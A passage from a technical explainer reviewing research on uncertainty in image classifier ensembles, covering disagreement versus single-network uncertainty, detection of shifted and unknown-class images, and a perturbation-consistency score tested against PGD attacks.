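The first part is the summed variance, which measures disagreement. The second is the average uncertainty of the single networks. For input C in the earlier example, where half the draws reverse the answer, variance contributes 0.480 of the total 0.500 and the single networks' uncertainty contributes 0.020. For input B, where every draw gives 0.5 to each class, all 0.500 comes from the single networks' uncertainty.

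If disagreement between networks were itself a sign of shift, shifted images would have higher variance than ordinary images with the same average single-network uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its images from ImageNet. For ImageNet, they came from ImageNetV2. The tests also included artificially corrupted versions of both datasets.

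Overall, variance was higher on the shifted images, as others had found. For each set, Abe and colleagues fitted a curve of expected variance against average single-network uncertainty. The curves for ordinary and shifted images nearly coincided. In the main examples, the areas under them differed by about 1%, and measuring disagreement with mutual information gave similar results. The researchers also shuffled ordinary and shifted images together 100 times and refitted the curves. In many cases, the real difference was no larger than chance would produce.

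There were exceptions among the artificial corruptions, such as one architecture under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Abe and colleagues give these less weight because they don't recur consistently across architectures and datasets. Results were more consistent under the natural shifts.

The summary statistic has two weaknesses. It adds up signed differences, so a higher variance at one level of average uncertainty can cancel a lower variance at another. It also gives little weight to the images that the networks are most certain about. Suppose the expected variance is 0.005 over the lowest tenth of the range of average uncertainty and 0.1 over the rest. Doubling the variance in the lowest tenth would raise the total area by only 0.55%. Confident errors fall there, so a 1% difference in area is little evidence about them.

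### Is this the same as equal confidence?

Abe and colleagues hold the average uncertainty of the single networks fixed, whereas a footprint's horizontal axis shows the confidence of the averaged prediction. Inputs A and C have the same average single-network uncertainty, but their confidences are 0.99 and 0.5.

The difference can change the answer. With two classes, U(p̄) equals 2c(1 − c), so images with equal confidence have the same total uncertainty. Suppose the following holds for ordinary and shifted images alike:

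- If the average single-network uncertainty is 0.1, the variance is 0.1 for 80% of images and 0.3 for the other 20%.
- If the average single-network uncertainty is 0.3, the variance is always 0.1.

Now suppose that 90% of the ordinary images but only 50% of the shifted ones have an average of 0.1. Some images with a total of 0.4, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.724, have an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, while others have an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. Among images with this total, the mean variance is 0.229 for the ordinary ones and 0.133 for the shifted ones.

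A plot could show shifted images with lower model uncertainty than ordinary ones at equal confidence, even though the two kinds behave identically in Abe and colleagues' comparison. This will tend to happen when a shift makes each network less certain, as it did in their data. With more than two classes, the effect is looser because confidence doesn't exactly determine total uncertainty. Their result still counts against using model uncertainty to detect shifted images, because that works only if shifted images have higher model uncertainty than ordinary ones at equal confidence.

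### What the disagreement measures

Abe and colleagues connect the variance with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. For any image and any true label,

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = Σₖ Vₖ

For input C, the members' average score is 0.980 and the ensemble's score is 0.500. The difference of 0.480 is the summed variance, so disagreement measures how much averaging improves on a typical member's prediction.

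One comparison paired an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network that had about the same overall Brier score. Their per-image gains over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is likely because both gains are measured from the same small network, but statistical tests couldn't distinguish this pattern from the one for two single networks or two ensembles of similar accuracy. The ensemble members seem to disagree mostly on images that a better network would handle better, including familiar ones.

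Disagreement can mark shift in principle. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5 on a line. Between −5 and 0, where it had no data, the variance of the plausible functions was much higher than among the training points, even at equal levels of noise. The comparison somewhat favors the Gaussian process, because its model used the true noise level at every point. An image classifier has to estimate the ambiguity of each image, and unfamiliar images can inflate that estimate. Comparing images with equal estimates may then remove part of the effect the test is meant to detect.

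All the shifted sets contained the classes the networks had learned, and none contained attacked images. The test also measured whether disagreement indicates shift, not errors, so among ordinary images with equal confidence, wrong predictions could still have more disagreement than right ones.

### Unknown classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to detect images of things the classifier had no label for. These images came from nine other sets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to textures, medical images and pure noise. The table gives the AUROC for telling them from images of the 200 classes. iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

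| Score | Average over nine sets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| Expected entropy | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Energy of one network | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| Average energy of the ensemble | 0.902 | 0.924 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth as much compute to train. Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, but on average it outperformed expected entropy alone by at most 0.001. On iNaturalist, adding mutual information made detection slightly worse.

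Xia and Bouganis also plotted mutual information at fixed levels of expected entropy. The distributions were similar for ordinary and unknown images, with slightly higher values for textures. This extends the finding of Abe and colleagues to unknown classes. As in that work, they held fixed the average uncertainty of the single networks, which differs from confidence.

Their explanation is that the unknown images already make each network uncertain, and uncertain networks are unlikely to disagree strongly. But high uncertainty doesn't by itself rule out strong disagreement. If five networks each spread their probability evenly over a separate set of 40 of the 200 classes, each would have an entropy of 3.69 nats, and mutual information would still reach its five-member maximum of 1.609 nats. Disagreement is more likely limited because networks trained on the same images spread their probability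 over similar classes when given an unfamiliar image.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. This set contains unknown objects chosen because a trained ResNet classifies them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were more confident on these images, which left more room for them to disagree. The selection may also have helped, since an image that one network classifies with high confidence needn't get the same prediction from five others. Of these experiments, this result comes closest to the hope of 2017, but nobody had optimised the images against the ensemble under test.

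To improve detection, Xia and Bouganis recommend averaging a better score across the ensemble instead of measuring disagreement. One such score is energy, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), calculated from a network's logits zₖ. Unlike the softmax probabilities, energy changes when all the logits rise by the same amount. On average over the nine sets, one network's energy did slightly better than any of the ensemble's entropy-based scores.

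### Two estimates that rise together

Expected entropy and mutual information were strongly correlated in a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, so plotting one against the other may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Of the 19 methods in the benchmark, 12 supply a distribution over class probabilities that the formulas can split into these two estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlations between the estimates ran from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 12 methods were at 0.93 or above. A second way of splitting the uncertainty gave similar results.

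Mucsányi and colleagues compared the disagreement among human labellers with the models' epistemic uncertainty to get their limit of 0.45 on the correlation that the data alone would produce. They conclude that the much higher correlations come from a flaw in the formulas.

That step is weaker than it looks because a few labels per image give only a rough idea of how ambiguous the image is, and noise in a measurement lowers its correlation with everything else. In the same benchmark, the methods' uncertainty estimates mostly correlated with human disagreement at only 0.37 to 0.46, even with the best available score for each method. So human disagreement tracked the estimates meant for data uncertainty about as well as it tracked those meant for model uncertainty. The estimates may mix the two kinds of uncertainty, or the human labels may be too noisy to set a limit of 0.45.

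Other evidence in the benchmark doesn't depend on that limit. The measures of disagreement were often not the best scores for detecting corrupted images, even though they were designed for this task. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the standard formulas with the best of the 12 methods at this task, its performance fell to that of a plain network.

The benchmark also measured how well uncertainty predicts whether an answer is correct, which matters more to most users. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of the plain network. Two methods that predict a Dirichlet distribution did considerably better, but they were less accurate classifiers, and the advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A draw-based method may still be worth using for its better average prediction, but this benchmark gives little reason to expect its uncertainty to predict errors any better.

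Dataset size also matters. When corruption reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 25%, uncertainty still ranked errors almost as well as before, but on CIFAR-10 it ranked them less well as accuracy fell. On nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on one dataset was a poor guide to their ranking on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less. Results from MNIST footprints should carry over to large photographs even less reliably.

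### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

The best argument for plotting model uncertainty as well as confidence is that it helps in choosing which images to label for further training. More labels help with unfamiliar digits but not with ambiguous, badly written ones, and confidence can't distinguish the two if both score 0.5. Someone who only wants to reject doubtful predictions doesn't need the distinction, because they can reject both kinds.

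Smith and Gal's interpolated digits suggested that mutual information can separate uncertainty due to overlapping classes from uncertainty due to missing data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives a cleaner example with two overlapping clusters of points. Draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo smoothly separated the two kinds of uncertainty, while at least one other method confused them in a square where the data were missing. So the distinction is real, and good draws can recover it in a small problem.

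High correlation also doesn't prove that two estimates measure the same thing. If every ambiguous image in a dataset were also rare, two perfect estimates would rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes this objection to the benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues. It favours testing whether each estimate follows the true uncertainty of its own kind and stays constant when only the other kind changes. For instance, one could randomise some training labels without changing the number of images, and check that the estimate of model uncertainty doesn't change.

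The formulas can still fail the stricter test. In one comparison in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, a pretrained model's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true *data* uncertainty, so it tracked the wrong kind of uncertainty almost perfectly. For a model trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.312. How well the axes separate therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the formula. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, which may have contributed to their high correlations.

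Using a different method for each kind of uncertainty doesn't guarantee separate estimates either. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) deliberately did this, and the rank correlation between the two estimates still reached 0.91 for the model trained with Bayes by Backprop. Without a known truth for each forecast, we can't tell from that correlation whether the estimates are mixed up or whether hard-to-predict days are also rare.

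*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) addresses that problem with 13 partly synthetic datasets whose posteriors are known, so researchers can compare each estimate directly with the uncertainty it is meant to measure. Known posteriors are not available for photographs, but results for ordinary ensembles on photographs suggest that disagreement between members mostly repeats information already in a single network's uncertainty. The main exception is images like those in ImageNet-O.

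### A second axis from somewhere else

A second axis can measure something other than disagreement between draws. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score. This score measures how far an image's activations inside the network lie from the average activations of the nearest class, allowing for their usual spread.

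The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with human disagreement, as a pure measure of unfamiliarity should. But it was the only method trained on examples of those corruptions, and its advantage vanished when the corruption became one level stronger. It also couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among ordinary images. A low correlation is easy to get, since random scores would have a correlation of 0 with any uncertainty estimate.

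Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, replace disagreement between versions of the network with instability under small changes to the image. They apply six mild changes: a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is

½ × (share of changes that keep the label) + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

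If five of the six changes keep the label and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.887.

They also derive when such a score can help. Call the gap between the two largest logits the margin. For the label to change, the predicted class's logit must fall and another's must rise by enough to close the gap between them. If the list of logits moves by a Euclidean distance d, the two movements together can close a gap of at most √2·d. So

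label changes ⇒ margin ≤ √2·d

With a margin of 3, the logits must move by at least 2.12 to change the predicted class. The margin comes from the unchanged image, so the altered copies can add information only through d, the distance the logits move. If the logits move by similar amounts for right and wrong predictions among images with the same original logits, no score built from these movements can improve on the best score built from the original logits.

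On clean images, model uncertainty added little once confidence was known. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. For convolutional networks that kept their ImageNet features, the consistency score had an AUROC 0.057 lower than plain confidence and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the share of changes that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

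The theory allows for a gain when something, such as noise or an attack that inflates confidence, has corrupted the original logits. A slight blur may undo part of the corruption and change the answer. Under noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. A predictor that combined consistency with confidence gained 0.13 AUROC when trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but only 0.002 when trained solely on other families of corruption.

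Kalita and Singh wrote down their predictions in advance, then tested attacks and unknown classes on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unknown classes came from CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble the known ones, and from SVHN, whose house numbers are very different. The table gives the AUROC for separating these images, and images attacked with PGD, from clean ones. Activation drift is how far a network's internal activations move under the same six changes.

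| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Activation drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

At a budget of 4/255, the attacked image had higher confidence in 89.5% of pairs and lower consistency in 80%. Apart from ties, both must be true in at least 69.5% of pairs. Rawat and colleagues hoped to find this pattern, though here the warning comes from changing the image rather than the weights.

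The consistency score did worse than confidence on unknown classes. Against PGD at 8/255, treating high confidence as the warning would have given an AUROC of 0.977, better than every score in the table, but an attacker could evade that rule as easily as with the cats and dogs.

All of these checks can miss errors that come from the training data. Kalita and Singh retrained the final layer of a network on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but the six changes left its labels for them unchanged 82% of the time. The members of an ensemble trained on the same images would probably make the same mistake and so agree with each other too.

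The PGD attacker in the table knew nothing of the detector. In a further test on four of the networks, the attacker also tried to keep the wrong answer stable under the six changes:

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
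| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a weight of 5, attacked images became more stable than clean ones, but few still fooled the network. Kalita and Singh infer that images made with this attack can rarely both fool the network and stay stable, but they do not claim robustness against stronger attacks. The middle setting already favors the attacker, with 86% success against a weak detector.

The trade-off may also come from how the attack works. A clean image is usually already stable, so a heavy weight on stability rewards the attacker for leaving the predicted label unchanged. Feng and colleagues avoided a similar conflict by attacking the prediction first and the uncertainty afterwards. It might also work here to push the image into the wrong class first and then look for a stable point within that class.
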